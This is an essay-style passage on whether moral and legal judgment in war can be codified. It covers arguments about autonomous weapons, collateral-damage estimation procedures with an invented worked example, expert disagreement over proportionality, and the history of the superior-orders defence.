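Dancy's claim is about what makes an act right or wrong once the facts are known. These three cases don't yet establish it, because they concern what the running is evidence of, and a formula can allow for the fact that evidence often means different things in different circumstances. So suppose the soldiers know who the man is. If he is a civilian who panicked, the fact that he is running away counts against shooting him, since any danger he seemed to pose is receding. If he is an enemy machine-gunner on his way to a better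 position, the same fact counts in favour of shooting at once, because in a minute he will be firing from behind a wall.

A defender of principles can say that the basic question in both cases is whether the man threatens people's lives, not whether he is running, and that a threat to life always counts in favour of stopping the person who poses it. But suppose he is a villager firing at soldiers who are murdering his neighbours. The danger he poses to the murderers hardly seems to give them any reason to shoot him. The defender can revise the principle to say that an *unjust* threat to life always counts. That may well be true, but someone then has to judge which threats are unjust.

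The same thing is likely to happen with other repairs. A critic can look for another exception if the new wording describes plain facts, and applying the wording takes judgment if it contains a moral word. This supports the weaker reading better than McDowell's appeal to plausibility does, because it gives a reason to expect the trouble to continue. It doesn't settle whether the exceptions eventually run out.

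### Principles that leave the weighing to people

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, had already proposed a middle position in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several "prima facie duties", including keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, helping others and not harming them. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it. On this view, the duty not to harm the machine-gunner still counts against shooting him, even when the duty to protect other people outweighs it.

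Ross refused to rank the duties or give them fixed weights. When they conflict, he thought, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion. He disagrees with Dancy about whether a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but his theory is still little help to someone programming a machine, because it lists the duties to weigh without specifying how much weight each should get in a given case.

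Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept Dancy's claim that a reason can disappear when circumstances change, but reply that a principle can include the conditions under which this happens. For example, having promised to do something is a reason to do it unless someone forced you to promise or the person you promised has released you. To rule out principles, Dancy would have to show that the list of conditions never ends.

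McKeever and Ridge also point to practical wisdom. A wise person has a finite mind and limited experience, yet copes with cases she has never met. That would be surprising if endlessly many unrelated factors could matter. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep looking for principles. But McKeever and Ridge don't claim to have a finished set, and an army would need one to program into a weapon.

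### Two arguments against autonomous weapons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this debate to autonomous weapons in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted an objection that would still hold if the technology improved, and they hoped it would not also apply to harmless inventions such as driverless cars.

Philosophical Disquisitions sets out their first argument in two premises and a conclusion:

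1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

They support the first premise with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that explicit instructions could ever reproduce people's unspoken know-how. They cite McDowell, Dancy and others for the second. They say that if they are right, the conclusion applies to all future artificial intelligence.

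That conclusion needs the stronger reading of the thesis, but the philosophers they cite mostly support the weaker one. Ross, for instance, says that people must weigh their duties without a formula, but not that nothing built differently from people could reach the same verdicts. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine might infer its own principles from examples instead of being given a list, a possibility that needs separate treatment.

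The argument also concerns whether a machine exercises moral judgment, since it might behave well without any. Purves and his colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as taking a shovel for a rifle, and practical ones, such as firing too late. They grant that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with none that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier would make 200 wrongful attacks and the machine 50. Preferring the soldier only for his moral judgment would be very hard to justify to the 150 additional victims.

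Their second argument is meant to hold despite this comparison. They hold that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war must act for the right reasons, a concern they trace to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to regard a fact as a reason, and they think machines have neither. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their main example. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion. He obeys orders and attacks only lawful targets, but the suffering he causes means nothing to him. Purves and his colleagues expect readers to find it troubling to send such a man to fight, and argue that sending a machine is troubling for the same reason.

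Most people would probably be troubled by his reasons, but they would also worry about what he might do once his orders changed. The example stipulates that he keeps to the rules, but it is hard to set that worry aside. Armies, meanwhile, mostly regulate conduct rather than motives. A soldier who kills a lawful target out of hatred hasn't committed a war crime.

Two of the original trio, Purves and Jenkins, later wrote with Michael Skerker about a weakness in the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they point out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable even to soldiers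 who will probably act for the right one.

Skerker and his colleagues argue instead that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. In their view, an army that sends a machine breaks this unspoken contract. The proposal would explain why killing by machine strikes many people as worse than killing by long-range missile. They say, however, that they are trying to state an existing aversion precisely, not to convert sceptics, and explaining an aversion does not justify it. A soldier might also reasonably care more about whether he survives than about who or what is entitled to shoot him.

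The 2015 argument may also apply to driverless cars. Dombrovszki observes that these cars may also have to make life-and-death choices, for example when a crash is unavoidable, and that they too will lack moral reasons. One could reply that cars are not made to kill people, but this makes the objection partly about the weapon's purpose, which a soldier's rifle shares.

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the second argument unsound, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both. Purves and his colleagues had called the lack of right reasons a serious objection, but one that other considerations could outweigh. They also accepted that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would, in that respect, be better than an ordinary one. Given these concessions, it matters again how many people each kind of weapon wrongly kills.

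### Schieman's three obstacles

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy accepts Arkin's aim of building robots that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and examines what following those laws involves in practice. He finds three obstacles.

One difficulty in programming legal rules is that they are of many kinds. A computer command names an exact condition and an exact action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0". A moral rule against harming people applies in war, in sport and between small children. Most laws are less exact than the command but more specific than the moral rule. They may require, permit or forbid an action, and they get their authority from different places. Soldiers handle these differences without thinking about them, but a programmer has to spell them out.

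Another obstacle is that the wording of rules can be vague. The law requires forces fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. Schieman compares this to telling his son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are hurting you", and even that needs conditions about how hard and how soon. He could say "unless it is strictly necessary", but that would bring back the vagueness he was trying to remove.

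He calls the third obstacle global reasoning, because people rarely apply one law by itself. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". In its 1956 manual, the US Army interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which nobody could work out from the word alone. Laws can also conflict with local orders. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, Schieman writes, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when they appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. The attacks may have been lawful, but they defeat some of the purpose of protecting ambulances.

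Schieman's argument doesn't require that morality be impossible to write down as rules. He treats the obstacles as hard engineering problems that someone may solve, perhaps sooner than expected. That makes his argument more modest than the 2015 one and harder to dismiss. But it relies on a demanding standard, in which following a law includes accepting it and acting because of it. He has some sympathy for the reply that armies need only machines whose behaviour complies with the law. He also doubts that anyone could confirm that a machine had learned the right rule from examples, since it might learn that attacking civilians is usually forbidden when the law always forbids it.

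The obstacles he raises are also smaller if people work through the law for the machine in advance. Lawyers and staff officers already do much of the work of reconciling the Hague Regulations with the Geneva Conventions, then give a private a short set of orders so that he doesn't have to do it before firing. They could do the same for a machine with a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles at sea, but hardly for one that had to patrol a town.

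### What rules are good for

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defended rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) while admitting that they sometimes produce bad results. A rule serves a purpose but never matches it exactly. The company commander's order not to call artillery within 300 metres of the village is meant to protect villagers, but it blocks a harmless barrage if they have all left, and it allows a shell that kills a family walking along a road 310 metres away. An officer who considered the purpose directly would do better in both cases, provided she was right about where the villagers were.

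The rule is useful when she is wrong. She may be frightened, or angry about a friend's death, or too ready to believe that the village is empty because she badly wants the guns. Schauer argues that a rule which gives some bad results can still do better than the judgment of the people who would otherwise decide. A rule also lets other people plan, as the villagers can if they know where shells will not fall.

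This weakens McDowell's argument as a guide to policy. He says that a code will produce results that strike us as wrong, but sometimes our judgment is mistaken and the code is right. The usual limits were written precisely for cases such as a commander under fire who feels certain that they shouldn't apply today.

The same reasoning explains why some bans have no exceptions. The code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army in the American Civil War let a commander in great difficulty refuse to take prisoners if they would endanger his own force. Later law removed this exception. The US Army's 1956 manual forbade commanders to kill prisoners even for self-preservation, and explicitly applied this ban to small commando operations. The international ban on torture also makes no exception for war or emergency.

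Under such a ban, an officer may not treat the advantage of killing a prisoner as a reason to do it. Some philosophers think killing a prisoner would be right in a hypothetical case where it saved a hundred people. But anyone who believed they were in an emergency could use an exception for emergencies, and frightened or vengeful soldiers are prone to believe that. If soldiers would misuse the exception much more often than they needed it, lawmakers should leave it out, even while accepting that following the rule may someday be wrong.

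Bans don't remove judgment entirely, because someone has to decide what falls under them. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department argued that pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. Their reading kept the ban but narrowed what it covered. A soldier may likewise have to decide whether a man with one hand raised is surrendering. But once he decides that the man is a prisoner, the soldier has no discretion to kill him.

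Prohibitions are also easier to codify than other duties because they can't conflict with each other. A person can obey all of them at once by doing nothing. But an army has to act in order to fight, and a list of forbidden acts doesn't determine which of the permitted ones a commander should choose.

### The naked soldier

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) the American political theorist Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who could have shot an enemy and didn't want to. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot a man who ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that a man doing this was visibly a fellow creature. On the Italian front, Emilio Lussu watched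 an Austrian officer light a cigarette and found he couldn't shoot him. The corporal beside Lussu wouldn't shoot the officer either.

Walzer doesn't conclude that it is wrong to shoot such men. They are still soldiers, and the conventions of war allow others to attack them. A particularist might say that Graves and Orwell noticed a reason that the conventions leave out. Nakedness would be odd to write into a rule, and it isn't always a reason for restraint, since a nearly naked swimmer carrying a mine deserves no special restraint.

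A defender of rules can answer that the rule worked properly. It permitted the shot without requiring it, so the soldiers who held back broke no law of war. But this answer raises a problem for weapons that attack every permitted target, because they cannot show mercy by holding back as the soldiers did. A designer could restore some of that mercy by programming the weapon to spare anyone who was washing or asleep, but enemy soldiers might then pretend to be asleep.

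The stories don't show whether the mercy was right. The man Orwell spared may have killed one of Orwell's comrades the next day. Mercy of this kind is also uneven, because it depends on one soldier recognising himself in another, and people may find that harder with enemies who look or live differently. It also varies from soldier to soldier. The bather Graves spared died anyway, because the next man to hold the rifle didn't share Graves's reluctance and shot him.

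### The goatherds

In June 2005 four US Navy SEALs were hiding on a mountainside in eastern Afghanistan, where they had gone to find a Taliban-aligned commander, when three unarmed goatherds, one of them a boy, came across them. Marcus Luttrell, the only member of the team to survive, describes what followed in *Lone Survivor* (2007). The team couldn't reach its headquarters by radio and, he writes, had nothing to tie the goatherds up with. The men discussed killing them. In his account they took a vote and his was decisive, though the father of the officer in charge has disputed that his son would have put it to a vote. They let the goatherds go. Within a few hours, fighters attacked and killed the other three SEALs, then shot down a rescue helicopter with sixteen men on board. Luttrell wrote that he regretted voting to release the goatherds.

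The case looks like the kind of exception that McDowell predicts. The rule against killing unarmed captives was clear, the team obeyed it, and nineteen Americans died. But when the SEALs made their decision, they knew only that the goatherds might talk. A rule that let patrols kill anyone who might give them away would permit killing almost every shepherd, child or traveller who came across one, including the many who would have said nothing. It also isn't certain that the goatherds gave the team away. Mohammad Gulab, the Afghan villager who later sheltered Luttrell, told *Newsweek* that the fighters had already heard the helicopter and followed the team's tracks.

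The ban ruled out killing the goatherds but left the men several other choices. They could release the goatherds at once, hold them for a while, take them along to a new position, or abandon the mission and try to get out. The best choice depended on the ground, the radio and how far away help was, so no general rule could have settled it. The case therefore supports both judgment and rules. The SEALs needed judgment to choose among the lawful options, but they were hunted, outnumbered and cut off, and in no position to judge well whether the goatherds should live.

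Luttrell owed his own life to a rule. Gulab's village took him in under a traditional Pashtun obligation to protect a guest, and kept him after the Taliban demanded that the villagers hand him over. They followed the rule even though they had strong reasons to make an exception for an American soldier whose presence put their families in danger.

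## How much of targeting has already been turned into procedure?

Most rules about attacks that endanger civilians require much more judgment from a soldier than the ban on killing prisoners does. Armed forces have still turned much of the work of applying them into procedure. The United States has a standard method, including the arithmetic, for estimating how many civilians a bomb will hurt, and for years it used a casualty figure to decide how senior the official approving an attack had to be. But no accepted procedure exists for deciding whether the expected harm is too great, and when researchers asked officers and scholars to decide, their answers varied widely.

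### What the treaty requires

The main rules come from *Protocol 1 Additional to the Geneva Conventions* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though American doctrine includes the three duties described here.

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.

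Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality. As reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, the rule prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. It compares the harm and advantage expected before an attack, so whether the attack is lawful under the rule does not depend on whether it actually kills nobody or far more people than anyone foresaw.

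Article 57 adds precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances don't permit it. Defenders have the same duties when they shoot. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on targeting decisions, points out that the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or defence".

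| Rule | What someone can check | What someone has to evaluate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction between people | Whether a man is firing a rifle | Whether bringing him ammunition is a "direct part in hostilities" |
| Distinction between objects | Whether soldiers are using a building | Whether destroying it offers a "definite" advantage |
| Proportionality | How many people live next door | Whether the expected harm to them is "excessive" |
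| Precautions | Whether anyone looked at recent images | Whether one more check was "feasible" |

Establishing the facts may be harder than making the evaluations. It can take weeks to find out whether a cellar contains rockets, and the answer may still be wrong. But opening the cellar door would settle that question, while no observation would settle whether nine deaths are excessive.

Lawyers can turn some evaluations into rules. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The guidance doesn't settle the cases between these two.

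### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what the commander could have known at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

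An American tribunal had taken a similar approach in 1948 to the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had evacuated and burned much of northern Norway because he expected the Soviet army to pursue him, which it did not. The judges thought he might have been wrong, but they acquitted him on that charge because the situation, as it appeared to him, could justify an urgent decision. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that investigators applying the law of war must likewise consider only information available when the commander decided. This requirement is meant to prevent outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

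A commander who ignores good information has not used it reasonably, so an honest belief isn't enough. But the standard gives little help in weighing military advantage against civilian injury. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value the two differently. It proposed relying on a "reasonable military commander", and accepted that commanders with different training and experience would not always agree in close cases. Like the rule to do what a wise person would do, the proposal leaves the conclusion to the person judging.

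### Lists and questions

Armies settle as much as they can before anyone has to make that judgment. Rules of engagement set some limits in advance, such as the 300-metre limit on artillery near the village, and can reserve some targets for senior commanders. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) sets out France's joint doctrine on estimating civilian harm. The most detailed American account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a classified edition has since replaced.

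Under the 2015 instruction, each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Analysts record what each place is for and draw its outline on a map. If fighters store weapons in a school, it can lose its protection, and the regional commander may approve it as a target. A hospital that the enemy misuses must first get a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply.

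A no-strike list protects a hospital only if the people attacking know where they are aiming. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the list, but the crew had taken off early without the list loaded and mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. Just before the aircraft fired, its crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

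For bombs, shells and missiles, the instruction asks five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

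Most of the instruction's technical detail concerns the second, third and fourth questions, although, according to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target. Even a perfect estimate of the harm around the white Toyota in Kabul would not have shown the drone's operators that the car's driver worked for a charity.

The method is not required for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft guns, including the types such gunships carry, and it doesn't limit self-defence. When time is short, a soldier or pilot near the target can make a simpler estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode with a higher risk.

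### A strike on a warehouse

An invented strike shows how the calculation works. An armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse. A block of flats is 40 metres from the point where the bomb would hit, a street market is 70 metres from it and a school is 400. The radii and population figures below are also invented, since the real radii are in restricted tables.

The method has up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a circle around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which usually has a smaller circle and more restrictions on the attack.

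At Level 1, the analyst confirms that someone has identified the warehouse and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. If half the building stored flour for the town, it would count as dual-use and go to Level 5, whatever lay inside the circles. The Level 1 circle, which allows for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory, has a radius of 800 metres and includes the flats, the market and the school. The Level 2 circle, for guided weapons in general, has a radius of 300 metres, so the school is outside it.

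At Level 3 the analyst chooses a particular bomb and fuze. The circle's radius is 150 metres if the bomb explodes on the surface and 80 metres if it explodes inside the warehouse, where the walls absorb many of the fragments. Both the flats and the market are still inside the circle. At Level 4 the bomb must explode inside the building or underground, and the analyst also considers how strongly the neighbouring buildings are built. The radius for damage to the flats falls to 50 metres, but the flats are still just inside it.

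At the first three levels, a circle marks where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound, so some danger remains outside it. The officials who chose 10 per cent over 1 or 20 judged how much risk was acceptable, and analysts now apply that judgment without having to make it again.

Level 5 estimates casualties with a formula:

Casualties = affected area in thousands of square feet × people per thousand square feet × casualty factor

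The casualty factor is always 1 or 0.25. It is 1 for people outdoors. For people in a neighbouring building, it is 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half of the circle, as the flats do, and 1 if the building reaches the inner half. The analyst estimates that the circle covers 40 per cent of the flats' 15,000 square feet and 25 per cent of the market's 8,000.

| Place | Affected area (thousand sq ft) | People per thousand sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Casualties by day | Casualties by night |
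| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flats | 6 | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 3 | 9 |
| Market | 2 | 10 / 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 23 | 9 |

Suppose the rules of engagement set a cut-off of ten. Only the daytime estimate exceeds it, so the analyst marks the target "low" with the restriction "night attack only". The commander can approve the strike without asking anyone more senior. If both estimates had exceeded ten, the decision would have gone to the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated it.

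The result depends heavily on the inputs. If families displaced by the fighting have doubled the number of people sleeping in the flats, the night estimate rises to 18. If the flats were 24 metres away instead of 40 and the other figures stayed the same, the casualty factor would rise to 1 and the estimate to 36. The instruction warns that these are estimates, not an exact science. They leave out unpredictable passers-by, weapons that malfunction and secondary explosions. In this case the largest danger to the flats may be the rockets in the warehouse, which the formula does not count.

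The worksheet also has earlier legal judgments built into it. If residents volunteered to shield the warehouse by standing on its roof, the American method would leave them out of the count, because it treats voluntary human shields as taking a direct part in hostilities. If the armed group had forced them onto the roof, or if nobody knew why they were there, the method would count them. Many lawyers dispute the American view of volunteers, but the analyst filling in the worksheet doesn't have to resolve the dispute.

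The commander still has decisions to make. Aiming 12 metres further from the flats would put them outside the 50-metre circle, but it might leave half the rockets intact. She also has to decide whether nine casualties would be excessive. Her answer might depend on whether the group was about to fire the rockets at a town or had only rusty rockets and no launchers, but the estimate would be nine in both cases.

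### Asking officers and scholars

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how people answer that last kind of question. The Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the team was a researcher, reports that they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or philosophy of war, 234 military officers from two countries, and a comparison group of laypeople.

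*Unreliable Protection* judged reliability by whether experts' answers converged, responded to relevant factors, and resisted bias. It found that the academics and officers responded well to relevant factors, unlike the laypeople, but neither the academics nor the officers reached a reasonable level of agreement.

These results are compatible. Suppose, using invented figures, that one officer would accept 5 civilian deaths to destroy a minor headquarters and 10 to destroy a major one, while another would accept 50 and 100. Both officers double the number for the major headquarters, but their limits differ tenfold. The nine people in the flats next to the warehouse would be safe only under the first officer's command.

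The experts' disagreement in the experiment suggests that they weren't applying a shared formula. Defenders of human judgment could say they would expect this if no formula exists. But the disagreement gives no reason to trust the experts' judgment, just as ten different diagnoses from the same scan would give a patient no reason to trust the radiologists who made them.

Another reply is that the law allows commanders a range of answers, and that both officers' answers fall within it. Courts may well see it that way. But if the range runs from 5 to 50, then within that range only the commander's conscience protects civilians.

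People answering a survey alone may disagree more than officers in a real headquarters, who talk to each other and to a lawyer. Discussion might also just lead everyone to adopt the senior officer's view. The same researchers could test whether headquarters disagree less by giving the cases to whole staffs. If different headquarters still gave very different answers, the survey method would be a less likely explanation for the disagreement.

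A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. It proposes using virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. A commander of good character would presumably take the people in the flats seriously and look hard for another way to destroy the rockets. That could prevent some deaths, but two conscientious commanders may still disagree about whether nine deaths are acceptable.

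The experts' sensitivity to relevant factors suggests that they share some understanding and mainly lack a common scale. An authority can choose one, as it does when it sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour for a residential street. The number is a decision rather than a discovery, but a shared limit makes drivers more predictable than separate judgments of what is safe.

### Numbers for acceptable deaths

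The United States has used casualty cut-offs as a partial scale of this kind. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, *The New York Times* reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

Cut-offs became common again in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, which attracted little attention according to Defense Daily, and later described the removal as one of the lessons of that campaign. Officials and advocates for civilian protection discussed whether to restore the cut-offs or find a non-numerical substitute. The estimation method survived, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes the casualty worksheet.

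Procedure has clear advantages. Two analysts who start with the same images and tables should reach similar estimates, even if their commanders would weigh the deaths differently. The worksheet also slows people down, because an analyst has to mark the market on a map and ask who is there at night, which a hurried staff might skip. A cut-off sends some decisions to an official who is further from the fighting and has not spent all week chasing the target.

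People can also check a written estimate afterwards. Defense Daily quotes an argument that comparing estimates with results would help commanders as well as civilians, because it would show where the method overstates the danger and where it understates it. The comparison works only if someone counts the dead accurately. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The New York Times Magazine*, reported in 2017 that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Recalibrating the method with the official figures would therefore have made it less accurate.

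The main danger of a cut-off is that staff come to treat any estimate below it as permission to strike. Schieman uses castling in chess as an example of a move that the rules allow but don't require. A player who castles whenever the rules allow will often play badly. Similarly, if the estimate is nine civilian deaths and the cut-off is ten, the commander is only allowed to decide for herself. She still has to ask whether nine deaths would be excessive, and Article 57 requires her to look for a way to reduce the number. But a busy staff may stop looking once the estimate is low enough that they don't need approval from Washington.

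*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian deaths caused by human-machine teams, discusses a broader version of this worry from the political scientist Neta Crawford. She argues that the law gives military necessity so much latitude that large-scale civilian deaths can be an "ordinary" result of military operations. Cut-offs for single strikes can hide such a total. Twenty strikes like the one on the warehouse would produce 180 expected casualties, but no estimate would exceed ten and no senior official would have to approve the total.

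A cut-off also leaves out military advantage. Human Rights Watch reported that all 50 acknowledged American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003 failed to kill their targets. Forces had located many of the leaders from satellite phones, which gave positions accurate only to within 100 metres. Counting the civilians nearby carefully does little to protect them if planners greatly overestimate their chance of hitting the target.

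These are good reasons to reject a cut-off as a test of what is lawful, but weaker reasons to reject one that triggers a second opinion. If an army drops the number without replacing it, staff can no longer use it to avoid responsibility, but they also lose an automatic reason to refer a strike upwards. A cut-off would do more good if it also applied to the running total and if reviewers sometimes rejected proposals.

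### Models of proportionality

Some researchers want to formalise the comparison itself. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a model that weighs incidental harm against the military advantage expected from an attack. The result of any such model depends on the weights. Suppose, in a simplified example not taken from that paper, that destroying the rockets is worth 60 points. If each expected casualty counts for 5 points, the harm comes to 45 and the attack is allowed, but if each counts for 8, the harm comes to 72 and it is not. Software can apply a weight consistently, but people have to choose it, and the experts in the survey would probably choose very different ones.

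Zurek, Kwik and van Engers go further and propose a framework for building distinction, proportionality and precautions into a military device. They base it on the targeting cycle, the series of assessments that commanders already make before using force. They leave it to military judgment whether to delegate these tasks in a particular case, and hold commanders responsible for knowing how reliable the device is and how it will probably behave.

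*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests avoiding most of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. An army could use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or have a commander judge proportionality in advance for a specific strike. It could also give each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", the amount of civilian harm the army would accept to destroy it. The article argues that these methods would let autonomous weapons perform most key tasks in conventional warfare.

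The first two methods are more convincing because they either remove the question or leave it to someone who knows about the particular attack. Giving every tank the same fixed value ignores the difference between one leading a breakthrough and one that has run out of fuel, although the law requires judging the concrete advantage of attacking each. Fixed values make more sense in a long war of attrition, where an army is trying to wear down the enemy's whole stock of tanks, but the army would still have to revise them as the war changed.

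A simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) shows how a formal model can depend on its builders' assumptions. A team of people and software had one hour to plan how to suppress an air-defence network without firing at it, weighing the military advantage against damage to civilian fibre-optic connections. The team could find a lawful balance at first, but the balance was fragile when uncertainty was high. The measure of military advantage fell sharply below zero, partly because the model tied it to authority. In law, military advantage depends on what the attack is expected to do to the enemy, so the drop may reflect the model's design more than the nature of proportionality.

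Legal scholars have objected to turning targeting into procedure. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that military use of AI is making the vaguer parts of targeting law more mechanical and objective. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, warns that lawyers help to mechanise judgment when they treat the law of war as something an algorithm could apply. He thinks most research focuses too much on whether new weapons are compatible with existing rules. He wants a law of war that makes room for emotion, imagination and a person's judgment in a particular situation, and that nobody could reduce to code.

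Kalpouzos is right that an estimate can distract from the question it was meant to inform. An officer who imagines the families asleep in the flats may look harder for another aimpoint than one who sees only the number nine on a worksheet. But his proposal would still let one officer accept 5 deaths where another would accept 50, and the families can't choose which of them decides. Requiring officers to explain in writing why they think nine casualties are acceptable, and another commander to review their reasons, would at least expose such differences without implying that a formula had settled them.

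## Why are soldiers responsible for acts done under orders, and who answers for a machine?

An officer who writes down her reasons for a strike knows that she may later have to defend them. The soldier who carries out her order shares the responsibility if he knew that the order was criminal, or if anyone could have seen that it was. Modern law generally excuses him if he believed the order was lawful and had no obvious cause to doubt it. Nobody can punish a machine that replaces him, and philosophers dispute whether anyone else can fairly take the blame for what it does. Usually someone can, but courts and governments have often let the responsible people go unpunished even when no machine took part.

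### How obedience stopped being an excuse

Courts rejected obedience as a complete excuse long before modern armies existed. Green (1993), in *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict*, describes the 1474 trial of Peter von Hagenbach, who had governed the town of Breisach for the Duke of Burgundy. Charged with crimes including murder and rape, he argued that soldiers owe their superiors absolute obedience. The judges rejected this defence, and he was executed. In 1900 a court in the British Cape Colony gave soldiers more protection, holding that an order protects a private who honestly believes he is doing his duty, unless the order is so manifestly illegal that he knew or ought to have known it was unlawful.

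Two German cases from 1921 show where that line falls. After the First World War, the Allies let Germany's supreme court, in Leipzig, try some of its own servicemen. *The Leipzig Trials*, a newspaper dispatch from that June, reports that the court acquitted an officer named Neumann, who had sunk the British hospital ship Dover Castle, because he had obeyed orders. The defence said the German Admiralty had authorised such attacks because the British were using hospital ships to carry troops and munitions.

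A month later the court convicted two officers over another hospital ship, the Llandovery Castle. A submarine had torpedoed it off Ireland in June 1918 and then fired on the survivors in their lifeboats. *Sinking of a Hospital Ship*, also a newspaper report, puts the dead at 234. The submarine's commander had fled, so the court tried his subordinates, Boldt and Dithmar. The judges accepted that subordinates need not question orders and can normally assume they are legal. But the rule against killing shipwrecked people was "simple and universally known", so the two men should have refused. The court treated their habit of obedience as a mitigating factor and sentenced each to four years in prison. Both escaped within a year. Unlike Neumann, they could not have believed that the attack on the lifeboats answered a British abuse.

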